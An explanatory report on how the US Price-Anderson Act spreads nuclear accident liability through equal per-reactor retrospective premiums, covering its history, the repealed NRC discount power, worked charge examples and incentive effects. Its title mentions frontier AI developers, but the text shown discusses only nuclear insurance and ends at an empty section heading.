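# Equal per-reactor charges in the US nuclear industry's shared accident insurance, and whether the model suits frontier AI developers

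## How American nuclear accident insurance is arranged in layers

The Price-Anderson Act is the United States law that governs insurance, liability limits and compensation for accidents at civilian nuclear plants. Congress passed it in 1957 and has renewed it ever since, most recently in 2024. Under the Act, if an accident costs the public more than the damaged plant's own insurance will pay, the companies that run the country's large reactors split the excess equally per reactor, up to about $158 million each. This share is the same however well a reactor is run and whether or not it had the accident.

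The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, grades every operating reactor each year. For 2025 it put 90 of the 95 in its top category and the other five lower, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The grades affect how closely the NRC inspects a plant, but not what its owner would pay into the shared pool after an accident.

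### Two aims and $560 million

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies possess and use fissionable material in quantity, which earlier law had restricted. Insurance then became the obstacle, because a major reactor accident looked unlikely but could cause damages far beyond the limits of any policy on the market. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress written for the NRC, explains that insurers were reluctant because the possible losses were catastrophic, nobody could predict them with much credibility, and there were very few reactors to spread them over. The insurers pooled their capacity to offer $60 million of cover. Power companies and equipment suppliers indicated that they would probably stay out of the business without some limit on liability. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is believable because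 a serious accident could cost far more than $60 million.

Congress had two aims in *Public Law 85-256* (1957), to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry. In practice, this meant providing money for victims and removing the threat of ruinous lawsuits. The licensee, the company licensed to operate the reactor, was responsible for the first $60 million of damages through its insurance. The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million, an arrangement called an indemnity. Those liable for an accident owed nothing beyond the combined $560 million, roughly $5 billion in 2019 dollars. A company considering building a reactor could therefore treat its worst case as an insurance bill. Victims had a guaranteed source of money, but the same limit capped what they could collect. The law's purpose clause offered public funds for only "a portion of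 the damages."

Congress expected the federal indemnity to shrink. From 1965, each dollar of private insurance above $60 million reduced it by a dollar, and in 1975 Congress added the industry-wide pool, at first with a limit of $5 million a reactor. The NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982. Eighty shares of $5 million came to $400 million, which, with the $160 million of private insurance then available, equaled the old total of $560 million. This effectively ended the government's indemnity for large reactors. Congress raised the maximum share to $63 million in 1988, and it has risen since. The pool began as a replacement for a government guarantee, so its purpose was to raise the money, and dividing the charge equally among reactors achieved that.

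### Today's layers

The bottom layer, called the primary layer, is the plant's own policy. Every site with a large reactor, meaning one with at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity (MWe), must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. The requirement is per site, so a plant with two or three reactors still needs only $500 million, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of insurance companies, writes the policies.

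Insurers set the $500 million figure. Congress requires large reactors to carry the most cover that private sources offer at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms, so licensees must buy more whenever ANI offers more. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) recounts that ANI told the NRC in July 2023 that it would raise its maximum from $450 million, with the new amount taking effect in January 2024. The NRC did not ask for public comment first, and comments could not have changed the amount because the NRC had no discretion over it.

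The insurance pays for public liability, the Act's term for legal liability to third parties for a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation. This includes injury, illness, death, property damage and the living expenses of people who have to leave their homes, but not damage to the plant. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family near a plant can't claim on its home insurance. The nuclear insurance also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the firm that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, and a claimant can bring the claim to the licensee.

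No accident has yet used up the primary layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to the largest claims, about $71 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The secondary layer covers claims above the primary layer's $500 million. Each covered reactor is charged an equal share of the excess, up to $158,026,000. If claims exceed the combined maximum charges, the Act allows a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which raises the maximum per reactor for one accident to about $165.9 million, spread over several years.

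In July 2025 the NRC counted 95 reactors in the pool, made up of 94 operating reactors and San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates but still takes part. With 95 reactors, the secondary layer holds about $15 billion. Adding the primary layer gives $15.5 billion for one accident, or $16.3 billion with the surcharge. By early 2026 the NRC was counting 95 operating reactors, including Palisades in Michigan, which had returned to operational status in 2025 but had not yet restarted, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The pool may therefore have grown to 96, which would add about 1 percent to these totals.

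If damages exceed those layers, further compensation depends on Congress. Under the statute, *Indemnification and limitation of liability* in the U.S. Code, Congress undertakes to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation" of the public. The statute names no source for the money. Taxpayers might provide it, or Congress could levy a new charge on reactor licensees, which the statute allows. Victims might wait some time for either. A federal court would have to approve a plan for sharing the available funds long before they ran out, because payments beyond 15 percent of them require such a plan.

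The first two layers also set the limit on liability. For a large reactor, all the liable parties together can owe no more for one accident than the amount of insurance the law requires, counting both layers and any surcharge. The $16.3 billion limit depends on how much insurance ANI will sell, how many reactors are in the pool and how far inflation has raised the maximum share, rather than being a sum Congress chose. In October 2020, with 94 reactors, the limit was $13.4 billion. When a reactor leaves the pool, the potential compensation for people living near each remaining reactor falls by up to $165.9 million.

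Whether claims would reach the limit depends on the accident. Arceneaux and colleagues looked at license renewal applications from a number of plants and took the most extreme accident each plant had modeled. The estimated economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. If claims matched the lowest figure, they would exceed the primary layer by $5.55 billion, and each of 95 reactors would owe about $58 million. If they matched the highest, every reactor would owe the maximum and about $40 billion in claims would remain. All of these accidents are very unlikely.

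Critics of the Act call the limit an unjustified subsidy, because it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident. Supporters answer that the Act assures victims of money that ordinary lawsuits might not produce, or not as quickly. The critics' complaint has little force if the cost is at the bottom of that range of estimates, because the industry would pay everything, but it has a great deal if the cost is at the top, because Congress or the victims would bear most of it.

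In the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2024, Congress extended Price-Anderson by 40 years, to December 31, 2065. The date matters mainly for new reactors, because a reactor that already has coverage keeps it for as long as it operates.

### A debt in place of a premium

Ordinary insurance premiums are due before any loss occurs. Drivers pay at the start of the year, the insurer pools their money to pay for that year's crashes, and drivers who don't crash get nothing back. Nuclear licensees also pay for the primary layer in advance, about $1.5 million for the average site in 2025, but they can get part of it refunded under an industry credit rating plan.

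In the secondary layer, unlike the primary, licensees pay nothing toward losses in advance. Congress called for premiums "deferred in whole or major part" until claims from an accident exceed the primary layer or look likely to. The statutory term for such a charge is "deferred premium," but the usual term is "retrospective premium." The $15 billion is therefore the total that licensees have promised to pay if needed. None has ever had to pay, because no accident has exceeded the primary layer.

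The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* requires each licensee to show the NRC every year that it could pay what it has promised. The licensee can use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a loan arrangement, government securities in escrow, or certified accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months. If a licensee fails to pay after an accident, the NRC may pay in its place and recover the money from it. The government then has a claim on all the licensee's property, and the NRC can suspend or end its license.

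The uniform premium that people describe under Price-Anderson is a contingent debt. Each reactor's licensee will owe an equal amount, but only if a bad enough accident happens somewhere in the country.

A charge that nobody has paid can still favor some people over others, as car insurance shows. Suppose each crash costs $10,000, and one driver crashes once in twenty years on average while another crashes once in four. Their expected losses are $500 and $2,500 a year. If an insurer charges them those amounts, leaving aside its own expenses, it is charging risk-based premiums, which rise with the insured party's expected losses. If it instead charges both drivers the average, $1,500, the lower-risk driver pays $1,000 a year toward the other's crashes. This is a cross-subsidy, the amount that lower-risk members of a pool pay toward the expected losses of higher-risk members.

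Insurance can also make people drive less carefully, because someone who knows that others will pay for part of a crash has less reason to slow down. Economists call this weaker incentive to prevent losses moral hazard. Unlike a flat premium, a risk-based premium restores some of that incentive, provided the insurer notices the bad driving and raises the price.

If the two drivers drop the insurer and agree to split every repair bill when it arrives, neither pays anything in January. But the bills still average $3,000 a year, each driver still expects to pay $1,500, and the careful one still covers $1,000 of the other's losses. Deferring the payment changes who holds the money in the meantime, but not the size of the cross-subsidy.

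The same calculation works for reactors. Suppose a pool has N reactors, reactor i has a yearly chance p_i of an accident whose claims exceed the primary layer, and the excess is always L dollars, small enough for the pool to pay in full. A risk-based charge for reactor i would be p_i × L a year. Under equal shares, every reactor has the same expected yearly charge, (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) × L / N, which is the average chance multiplied by L. Reactors safer than average are therefore charged more than the risk-based amount, and more dangerous ones less. The size of these differences is hard to know, because nobody can observe p_i directly and accidents this large are too rare to reveal it, which is a real argument for not trying to charge by risk.

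In the U.S. Code's *Premiums and limitations on coverage and claims*, Congress directed that premiums for the federal government's aviation insurance reflect the risk involved "to the extent practical." The current nuclear statute has no such instruction for the industry's secondary layer.

The formula also gives the size of the moral hazard. If the operator of reactor i spends money on safety and lowers p_i by d, expected claims on the pool fall by d × L, but the operator's own expected charge falls by only d × L / N. With 95 reactors in the pool, a company that owns one of them keeps about 1 percent of the saving, and the other owners get the rest. In the $6.05 billion accident, a one-reactor company whose carelessness was the sole cause would pay $58 million of the $5.55 billion excess. It would also have a wrecked plant, which is a strong reason for care apart from the pool. For damage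 above the liability limit, the company would pay nothing unless Congress decided to charge the industry more.

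## The power to charge lower-hazard reactors less, granted in 1975 and repealed in 1988

The law did not always require equal shares. From 1975 to 1988, the NRC could set a lower retrospective premium for a reactor that was less hazardous than others. There is no sign that it ever did so, and Congress removed the power in the 1988 Act that also raised the maximum charge from $5 million to $63 million.

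### The 1975 text

Congress created the secondary layer in *Public Law 94-197* (1975). The law told the NRC to set a standard premium of between $2 million and $5 million for each large reactor. After an accident that used up the primary layer, a licensee would owe no more than its "pro rata share" of the claims, capped at that amount per reactor. Congress also allowed the NRC to set a lower premium for an individual reactor, taking into account "the facility's size, location, and other factors pertaining to the hazard."

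This fell well short of a system of risk-based premiums. Congress allowed but did not require the NRC to vary the charge, and the NRC could only lower it. If the standard premium had been $5 million, the NRC could have charged a small reactor in open country $3 million, but it could not have charged a large one near a city $7 million. To get a wide spread of charges, the NRC would have had to start at the top of the range and give discounts to all but the most hazardous reactors, and each discount would have left less money in the pool.

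A discount might also have made no difference after a moderate accident, because it lowered only the maximum a reactor could owe. Suppose 80 reactors had to cover $80 million of claims above the primary layer. If "pro rata" meant equally per reactor, each would owe $1 million, including any whose maximum the NRC had cut to $3 million. Congress did not define "pro rata" in that section, so the NRC might have been able to interpret it differently.

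Nuclear law already had precedents for charging by hazard. Congress used almost the same words about size, location and hazard to let the NRC reduce the primary insurance that smaller facilities had to carry. The fee that licensees paid for the federal indemnity also rose with size. It was $30 a year for each megawatt of thermal capacity, so the owner of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year before any reductions. As the pool took over from the indemnity, a charge per reactor replaced this fee.

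### The reasons Congress recorded

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained the bill in a November 1975 report, which is in the White House's file on the bill, *H.R. 8631* (1975).

The committee traced the retrospective premium to a proposal by the nuclear liability insurance pools, the groups of insurers that sold the primary layer. It adopted their plan with some changes. Its report did not discuss the alternatives, which included a contingent fee designed by staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. Congress had passed nearly the same bill in 1974, but President Ford vetoed it because of an unrelated clause that would have let Congress block the law after he had signed it. He had no objection to the premium system and signed the second version on December 31, 1975.

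The insurers had little reason to propose risk-based premiums for this layer, because they would bear few of its losses. An insurer that pays claims with its own money loses if it undercharges a dangerous customer, but here the insurers would mostly pass on what the licensees paid. The master policy, which took effect on August 1, 1977, and is reproduced in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, limited the insurers' liability to the retrospective premiums they received from licensees, plus a contingent liability of their own. Insurance representatives had told the committee that the pools could at first cover up to $30 million of unpaid premiums. The committee did not discuss the insurers' incentives, so this explanation is an inference from the policy's terms.

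It did explain the $2 million to $5 million range. The committee wanted the federal indemnity to end as soon as was reasonably feasible, so it set a minimum, and it told the NRC to treat 1985 as a guideline for the end date. It set a maximum because it feared that a larger potential debt would make it harder for smaller utilities to raise capital. Its report included projections of how fast each premium would replace the indemnity, using NRC forecasts of reactor construction and assuming that the primary layer stayed at $125 million:

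| Standard premium per reactor | First year with no federal indemnity | Reactors expected that year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1986 | 218 |
| $3 million | 1984 | 165 |
| $4 million | 1982 | 116 |
| $5 million | 1980 | 88 |

The minimum premium would therefore have missed the 1985 target by a year even if the industry had grown as fast as forecast.

The committee said much less about lower charges for individual reactors. It named size and location as possible grounds, and said only that the NRC should be able to vary the premium if it found that variations "are warranted." It gave no criteria and no estimate of how far the charges might differ. The Office of Management and Budget, in its memo to Ford, thought the NRC might also lower premiums as more reactors joined, since each would then need to contribute less. That reduction would have applied to every reactor, regardless of its risk.

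These reasons explain why Congress wanted a pool and how large it wanted the pool to be, but not why every reactor should owe the same amount. The committee started from equal division, as in its example of 100 reactors providing $300 million at $3 million each.

The nearest thing to a principle comes from a study by Columbia University's Legislative Drafting Research Fund, which the committee quoted at length. The researchers judged what would happen if Price-Anderson expired partly by whether the cost of an accident would be spread efficiently and equitably, and partly by whether the industry would bear it. An equal split does well on both tests. But the researchers counted the cost as internalized if the nuclear industry paid it, without asking whether the companies that created more of the risk paid more, which matters for each operator's incentive to prevent accidents.

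The committee also had a legal reason to avoid describing the charge as a payment for other companies' accidents. Representatives of publicly owned utilities testified that some state constitutions barred public bodies from lending their credit. A promise to help pay for another company's accident might break that rule. The committee replied that the premium did not make one licensee responsible for another's debt and had basically the same status as any other insurance premium. To strengthen the point, Congress let the NRC limit the annual charge per reactor.

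That reply fits awkwardly with equal shares, because the price of ordinary insurance usually depends partly on the buyer's own risk. The less a licensee's charge depends on its own reactor, the more it resembles paying part of someone else's costs.

Congress made participation compulsory for every large reactor, including those already operating. The committee reasoned that leaving out existing licensees would cause confusion and delay the end of the indemnity. Compulsion also makes equal charges sustainable, although the committee did not make this argument. In a voluntary pool, the owners of the safest reactors would pay more than their expected losses and might leave. Their departure would raise the average risk and expected charges of the remaining members, giving the next-safest owners a reason to leave.

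Representative Teno Roncalio of Wyoming, who opposed the bill, argued that full financial responsibility would make any company act more responsibly, and that manufacturers would make better products if they had to pay for the damage their products caused. He cited William Kriegsman, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had predicted that nuclear valves would leave the factory in better shape if Congress got rid of Price-Anderson. Roncalio wanted the industry to buy its insurance on the open market and Congress to abolish the limit on liability.

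His argument was strong, but it addressed only the liability limit and the government's guarantee of unpaid premiums. He did not object to equal shares or ask the NRC to use its power to vary them. Congress heard the argument that Price-Anderson weakened incentives for safety, but nobody in the committee's report connected it to the sentence about hazard. The committee praised federal licensing and inspection as an "unprecedented program of loss prevention," but it was comparing the Act with disaster relief and flood insurance, not defending a uniform premium.

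### How the NRC set the charge

The NRC had a year to set up the system. To help choose a premium, it published *Financial Implications of Retrospective Premium Assessments on Electric Utilities* (Melcher 1976), a study by a finance professor at the University of Colorado. Melcher wrote that the NRC had to decide how much to charge per reactor and how many times it could charge that amount in a year.

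The committee's concern about raising capital had some basis. Melcher found that the return on common equity at the larger private utilities had fallen from 12.6 percent in 1965 to 10.7 percent in 1974. Among the 131 utilities with bond ratings in both 1965 and 1975, the number in the top two categories fell from 79 to 44. A low premium would have been easier on these companies, but it would have kept the government involved for longer. By 1976 the NRC's staff expected 174 reactors in 1985, 20 fewer than in the forecast Congress had used. Melcher concluded that a premium of $2 million per reactor would not end the indemnity by 1985. A premium of $3 million would if the new forecast held, and $4 million or $5 million would leave more room for construction delays.

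The delays were much longer than either forecast allowed for. Under Melcher's figures, 116 reactors would have been operating in 1982, but the pool reached only 80 that November, when $5 million from each was just enough to end the government's indemnity. At $3 million each, the government would still have been responsible for $160 million.

The indemnity could end at that point only if every reactor owed the full $5 million, so the NRC was not giving discounts at the time. If it had reduced the charge by $1 million for 20 reactors, the pool would have been $20 million short, and the indemnity would have continued until four more reactors joined at the full rate.

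From the beginning, the NRC planned to require the same financial guarantee for every large reactor. It published its plans for guaranteeing the premiums in the Federal Register on January 3, 1977. In a letter that June to Northern States Power, a Minneapolis utility, the NRC (1977) explained that licensees would have to guarantee $10 million for each large reactor they operated, enough to cover two premiums at the $5 million maximum. The NRC did not mention any reduction for size, location or hazard, or give a reason for using the same figure for every reactor.

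Congress had given the NRC a target date for ending the indemnity but had made varying the charge optional, and varying it would have made the target harder to reach. This is a likely reason the NRC did not use the power, but no document from the time shows it reasoning this way.

Another possible explanation is that a discount would have been worth very little. The committee took its view of accident risk from the Reactor Safety Study, a federal study directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The study estimated that a group of 100 reactors had about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident causing $150 million of damage. Even if every such accident cost each reactor the full $5 million, the expected charge would be $5,000 a year per reactor, and halving the premium would save a low-hazard reactor's owner $2,500 a year. The true saving would be smaller, because $150 million of damage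 would exceed the primary layer by only $25 million, or $250,000 per reactor.

Even if the chance were ten times higher than the Rasmussen study estimated, the owner would save at most $25,000 a year. Hearings on how hazardous each reactor was could easily have cost the industry and the NRC more than that. Taking size and location into account would have cost less, since the NRC already knew both. The study also found that damage depended partly on how many people lived around the plant, so there was evidence that location mattered.

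### The 1988 repeal

The *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988* ended the power to give discounts by striking "the fifth and sixth sentences" of section 170 b. of the Atomic Energy Act. In the 1975 version of that section, the fifth sentence let the NRC limit the premiums it charged per reactor in one year. The sixth let it charge individual reactors less because of their size, location or hazard.

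Congress replaced the fifth sentence with a fixed limit of $10 million per reactor per year. It replaced the sixth with a power to postpone payment. The NRC can now reduce a reactor's annual installment if more than one nuclear accident happens in the same calendar year. It can also do so for a company with several reactors if the full installment would cause undue financial hardship to the company or its customers. In both cases the licensee must pay the difference within a reasonable time, with interest based on the government's borrowing costs.

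Suppose a company had four reactors in 1988 and an accident elsewhere was bad enough to require the maximum charge. The company would owe $252 million, at up to $40 million a year. If the NRC found that this caused undue hardship, it could accept $20 million in the first year, but the company would still owe the other $20 million plus interest. A low-hazard discount under the 1975 law would have reduced the total.

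The new power to grant hardship relief doesn't take into account how dangerous a reactor is. A badly run company in financial trouble could qualify for relief, and an excellent safety record would not qualify a company that has plenty of cash. A company with only one reactor cannot get relief, however small the company is. This is odd given the committee's concern for small utilities in 1975, but the annual limit already protects such a company from having to pay the whole $63 million at once.

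Spreading the payments over several years could have delayed compensation to victims, so Congress required the NRC to cover any shortage by asking for an appropriation or, with Congress's approval, borrowing from the Treasury. The NRC would repay the money with interest out of later premiums.

Congress gave no reason for the repeal in the section that enacted it. Any explanation would be in the committee reports and debates on the bill, H.R. 1414, so the reasons below are inferences from the law itself.

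Congress may have repealed the power partly because the federal indemnity had ended. During the phaseout, taxpayers would have covered any discount through the indemnity. Once it was gone and the liability limit depended on the size of the pool, a discount would have reduced the money available to victims. With 100 reactors at $63 million each, the pool would hold $6.3 billion, and a 20 percent discount for half of them would remove $630 million.

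This is a good reason to reject discounts without surcharges, but not risk-based charges in general, because Congress could have allowed surcharges as well. If half of those 100 reactors owed $53 million and the other half $73 million, the pool would still hold $6.3 billion. Victims would have the same protection, provided that the owners of the more hazardous reactors could pay.

Congress may also have repealed the power because it had served no purpose, or may have doubted that the NRC could measure hazard well enough to charge reactors different amounts. That doubt is a more convincing explanation for the quality of a plant's management than for its size and location.

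### The maximum charge since 1988

Congress repealed the power to charge lower-hazard reactors less just as rising charges made the differences between reactors matter more. Between 1975 and 1988, the maximum charge per reactor rose more than twelvefold, or nearly sixfold after adjusting for inflation.

Later increases have mostly kept pace with inflation. When Congress amended Price-Anderson again in 2005, it set a maximum of $95.8 million and changed how the law counts some groups of small modular reactors, but it did not restore the power to charge lower-hazard reactors less. In the Federal Register (2005), the NRC described the 1988 system it was updating as an annual payment for each reactor, up to a total that rose with inflation.

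The NRC must adjust the maximum for consumer prices at least once every five years, according to its *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2013). It first did so in September 2008. In 2013 it raised the maximum from $111.9 million to $121.3 million, according to World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted*. By 2023 the maximum had reached $158 million, about two and a half times the 1988 figure. Consumer prices rose by about the same proportion over those 35 years.

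Under the 1975 power, the owner of a low-hazard reactor could have saved at most $5 million after an accident. If the NRC still had that power, it could reduce a charge of up to $158 million.

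## What each reactor would owe after an accident

A short formula gives each reactor's charge for total claims of C and a pool of N reactors:

charge per reactor = the smaller of (C − $500 million) / N and $158,026,000

If claims stay below the $500 million primary layer, nobody owes anything.

The division by N comes from the rule in the U.S. Code that a licensee pays no more than its "pro rata share" of the claims. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that this share is the licensee's own maximum premium divided by the sum of all licensees' maximum premiums. Every reactor has the same maximum, so a licensee's share is its number of reactors divided by N. The reactor that had the accident counts as one of the N.

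The NRC's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* limits each reactor's payments to $24,714,000 per accident in one calendar year. The 5 percent surcharge can raise the total by up to about $7.9 million. These limits apply to each accident separately, so two very bad accidents could cost each reactor $316 million before surcharges. The dollar limits were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR, and the NRC must next adjust them for inflation by 2028.

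### Three accidents

Suppose an accident leads to $1 billion in claims. The primary layer pays half, and 95 reactors split the other $500 million equally. Each owes about $5.3 million, which is within one year's limit.

If claims reach $5 billion, the excess is $4.5 billion and each licensee owes about $47.4 million per reactor. That is more than the annual limit, so for each reactor the licensee pays $24.7 million in the first year and $22.7 million in the second.

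Claims of $15.5 billion use up the secondary layer. Each reactor then owes the full $158 million, in six annual payments of $24.7 million and a final payment of $9.7 million in the seventh year. The surcharge, if needed, would also fit into that year.

Because of the annual limit, 95 reactors can provide only about $2.35 billion a year. With the primary layer, that covers an accident of up to about $2.85 billion within a year. The Congressional Research Service points out that the limit could slow payments to the public after a larger accident. Federal advances could fill the gap, but the premiums that repay them have a fixed maximum. If claims had already used up the layer of reactor premiums, interest on the advances would apparently leave less for victims.

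### The bill for a large fleet and for a single reactor

The energy company Constellation (2025) describes its nuclear fleet as the nation's largest. It operates 21 reactors, according to *Constellation Energy Corp* (2026), a report by student analysts at the University of Iowa. If those count as 21 full shares out of 95, Constellation would pay about 22 percent of the pool's bill for any accident, wherever it happened.

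| Total claims | Owed per reactor | Years to pay | Owed on 21 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5.3 million | 1 | $111 million |
| $5 billion | $47.4 million | 2 | $995 million |
| $15.5 billion | $158.0 million | 7 | $3.3 billion |
| $16.3 billion, with the full surcharge | $165.9 million | 7 | $3.5 billion |

Constellation's estimate is close to this. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of a securities filing, it estimates its share at about $3.5 billion, with no more than $520 million due in one year. It bases the figure on its ownership interest in each reactor, which matters because some reactors have more than one owner.

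A company with one reactor would owe the amount in the second column. Evergy, a utility in Kansas and Missouri, comes close to this. It owned about nine-tenths of one reactor, Wolf Creek, when Arceneaux and colleagues studied its accounts. Its share of the maximum charge today would be about $142 million in total, or $22 million a year.

The larger company might find its bill harder to pay, even relative to its size, because a charge per reactor is hardest on companies that earn most of their money from reactors. In 2018 a charge of $20 million per reactor would have taken about 3 percent of Evergy's pre-tax earnings and about 16 percent of Exelon's. Exelon owned 17 reactors at the time and spun off its fleet as Constellation in 2022.

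### Whether the companies could afford it

When Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988, it was trying to balance compensation for victims against the burden on utilities. It noted that the sum was less than a third of the premiums a utility would pay, on average, over a reactor's 40-year life. The annual limit serves the same purpose, and the NRC has tested several times whether companies could pay it.

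For the 2021 report to Congress, Arceneaux and colleagues used the 2018 accounts of eight companies to calculate how paying between $5 million and $150 million per reactor in a single year would affect each company's cash flow, earnings per share, return on shareholders' equity and interest coverage. The annual limit at the time was about $20.5 million per reactor. They calculated interest coverage by adding a company's net income to its interest bill and dividing the total by the interest bill, and they treated a result below 2 as a sign of hardship.

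They concluded that licensees could afford the charge at its limit at the time. For seven of the eight licensees, the highest affordable annual charge was between $20 million and $50 million per reactor. None of them could have afforded a charge of $150 million in one year. Exelon's interest coverage would have fallen from 2.36 to 2.15 with a charge of $20 million per reactor, and to 1.83 with a charge of $50 million. Its earnings per share would have fallen by 12 percent at the lower charge and 37 percent at the higher one. Today's limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of the $20 million to $50 million range, so the conclusion probably still holds for a company in a normal year.

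Some of the results are less informative than they look. Two companies, Pacific Gas and Electric and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, already had interest coverage below 2 before paying anything. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had explained why 2 was the right threshold.

The eighth company, FirstEnergy, failed the cash-flow test at every level, but the calculation overstates its problems. A charge of $5 million on each of its four reactors would cost $20 million before tax, yet its calculated cash flow falls by $340 million. Most of that drop seems to come from using a lower net income figure whenever there is a charge. FirstEnergy did have real problems, and its power-generating subsidiary had filed for bankruptcy in March 2018. Pacific Gas and Electric, a separate company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

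The test also covered only one year, but the maximum charge takes seven years to pay. Arceneaux and colleagues point out that a company might be able to make three annual payments of $20 million but not a fourth.

A more serious problem is that the charge would fall due after a disaster, whereas 2018 was an ordinary year for the industry. In *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization*, the lawyer Guttman (2002) told a Senate committee that an accident might lead to shutdowns across the industry. A fleet owner would then owe hundreds of millions of dollars just as its reactors stopped earning money. Such shutdowns are plausible because regulators might close similar reactors while they looked for the same fault. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, every reactor in Japan eventually shut down for a time. The NRC's affordability test would be more useful if it assumed a year without nuclear revenue.

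### What happens if a licensee doesn't pay

ANI, which administers the secondary layer, would cover the first $30 million of unpaid premiums after one accident, or the first $60 million after more than one. A licensee that defaulted would have to repay ANI with interest.

Insurers offered Congress the same $30 million backstop in 1975, when it could have covered the full charge for six reactors. It would now cover less than a fifth of the charge for one. Constellation's first annual payment after a very large accident would be about $519 million, and if the company missed it, ANI would cover about 6 percent.

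The NRC would have to pay the rest and recover it from the licensee, with a lien on the company's property as security. If the NRC finds that the company can afford to repay but the company hasn't done so after 120 days, the NRC will move to suspend its license for 30 days. If the company still doesn't repay, the NRC can terminate the license. The law also lets the NRC write stronger terms into these agreements, including a claim on the plant's revenue and advance consent to automatic revocation.

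These penalties would work better against a company that refuses to pay than against one that can't. The 120-day rule applies only to a licensee that the NRC considers able to repay. Taking away an insolvent company's license would also stop it from running its reactors to earn the money it owes.

If a company defaulted, the other licensees would still owe their own shares of the accident's cost, but they would not have to cover its share. What they owe depends on how many reactors are in the pool, not on how many owners pay. Premiums must normally repay any money that Congress advances, but the statute exempts money provided to cover defaults. Taxpayers would therefore bear the loss if the NRC couldn't recover it from the defaulting company.

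Guttman thought the NRC should prevent this problem by examining reactor buyers more closely. He cited a 2001 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, that criticized the NRC's review of the merger that created the country's largest nuclear fleet, then 16 plants. The new owner had offered no guaranteed revenue beyond what it earned by selling electricity on the market, and the NRC had not asked for any. The report was about the cost of dismantling old reactors, but Guttman argued that the same weakness could affect retrospective premiums. He suggested that buyers might have to pay in advance or set money aside. This would make the pool more reliable, but companies would lose the main attraction of a deferred charge, which is being able to use the money for something else in the meantime.

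### How much an operator gains by reducing its risk

A company that owns k of the 95 reactors pays k/95 of every bill, so it keeps k/95 of what the pool saves when one of its reactors becomes safer. That share is only about 1 percent for the owner of a single reactor, and 22 percent for Constellation. Mergers therefore strengthen the incentive to prevent accidents, but they also increase the amount that one bankruptcy could leave unpaid.

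Now suppose the reactors divided each bill in proportion to their risk. Let p be the yearly chance of an accident at one reactor, P the total for all 95, and X the cost of an accident to the secondary layer. That reactor would pay a share of p/P whenever an accident happened anywhere, so its expected yearly charge would be:

P × (p/P) × X = pX

If the operator cuts p by d, its expected charge and the pool's expected costs both fall by dX. The operator keeps the whole saving because a bill becomes less likely and its share of any bill shrinks. The other owners' expected charges stay the same. This works only if someone measures each reactor's risk correctly and updates the shares when the risk changes.

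A rough calculation shows how much money is at stake. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 5 percent over ten years, apparently for the whole American fleet. That is about 0.5 percent a year, or 1 in 19,000 for an average reactor. Most such accidents might never touch the secondary layer, as Three Mile Island didn't, but suppose that every one cost it $4.5 billion. An average reactor would then add about $237,000 a year to the pool's expected costs, and an operator that halved its risk would save the pool about $118,000 a year. It would keep:

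- about $1,250 a year under equal shares, if it owned one reactor
- about $26,000 a year under equal shares, if it owned 21
- the full $118,000 under shares proportional to risk

Equal shares take away almost all of a one-reactor company's reward for reducing risk, but that reward was not large to begin with. Even if every core-damage accident used up the whole secondary layer, halving the risk at an average reactor would save only about $395,000 a year. Few owners would make a major safety investment for that. A risk-based charge would matter more for a reactor that was much more dangerous than average, or if the official estimates of risk were far too low. At ten times the average risk, halving the chance of a $4.5 billion bill would be worth about $1.2 million a year.

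The derivation leaves out the owner's other losses, which give the owner a much stronger reason to avoid accidents. The cleanup at Three Mile Island took around 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times as much as the public claims. At the same average risk, an operator that halved its chance of a $973 million cleanup would save about $26,000 a year. That is about 20 times what a one-reactor owner would save on its share of a $4.5 billion bill, even without counting the value of the lost reactor. Property insurance reduces the owner's loss, but a company still has a lot to lose from an accident even if it pays the pool the same charge as everyone else.

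The liability limit weakens the incentive, and risk-based shares could not fix this, because operators pay nothing for damage above the limit however they divide the bill. If an operator reduced the cost of its worst possible accident from $50 billion to $20 billion, the public would be $30 billion better off, but the pool would save nothing. Arceneaux and colleagues describe a similar problem with government indemnities, where an operator has less financial reason to concentrate on preventing very large releases of radiation if it would owe the same amount for a smaller one. They put the damage from Fukushima at more than $200 billion. If an American accident cost that much, the two insurance layers and the surcharge would cover about 8 percent.

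Removing the limit while keeping equal shares would expose each company to unlimited debt for other companies' mistakes. At a Senate hearing in 2002, a witness from ANI suggested that very few utilities in New York, if any, would accept responsibility for an accident in California on those terms. ANI had an interest in keeping the law as it was, but his point is reasonable, because a company can plan for a debt of $158 million per reactor but not for an unlimited one.

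Under equal shares, the other owners receive most of the benefit when one operator becomes safer, so they have a reason to press it to improve. Any such pressure would be separate from the charge's effect on the operator's own decisions.

### The subsidy and the transfer between reactors

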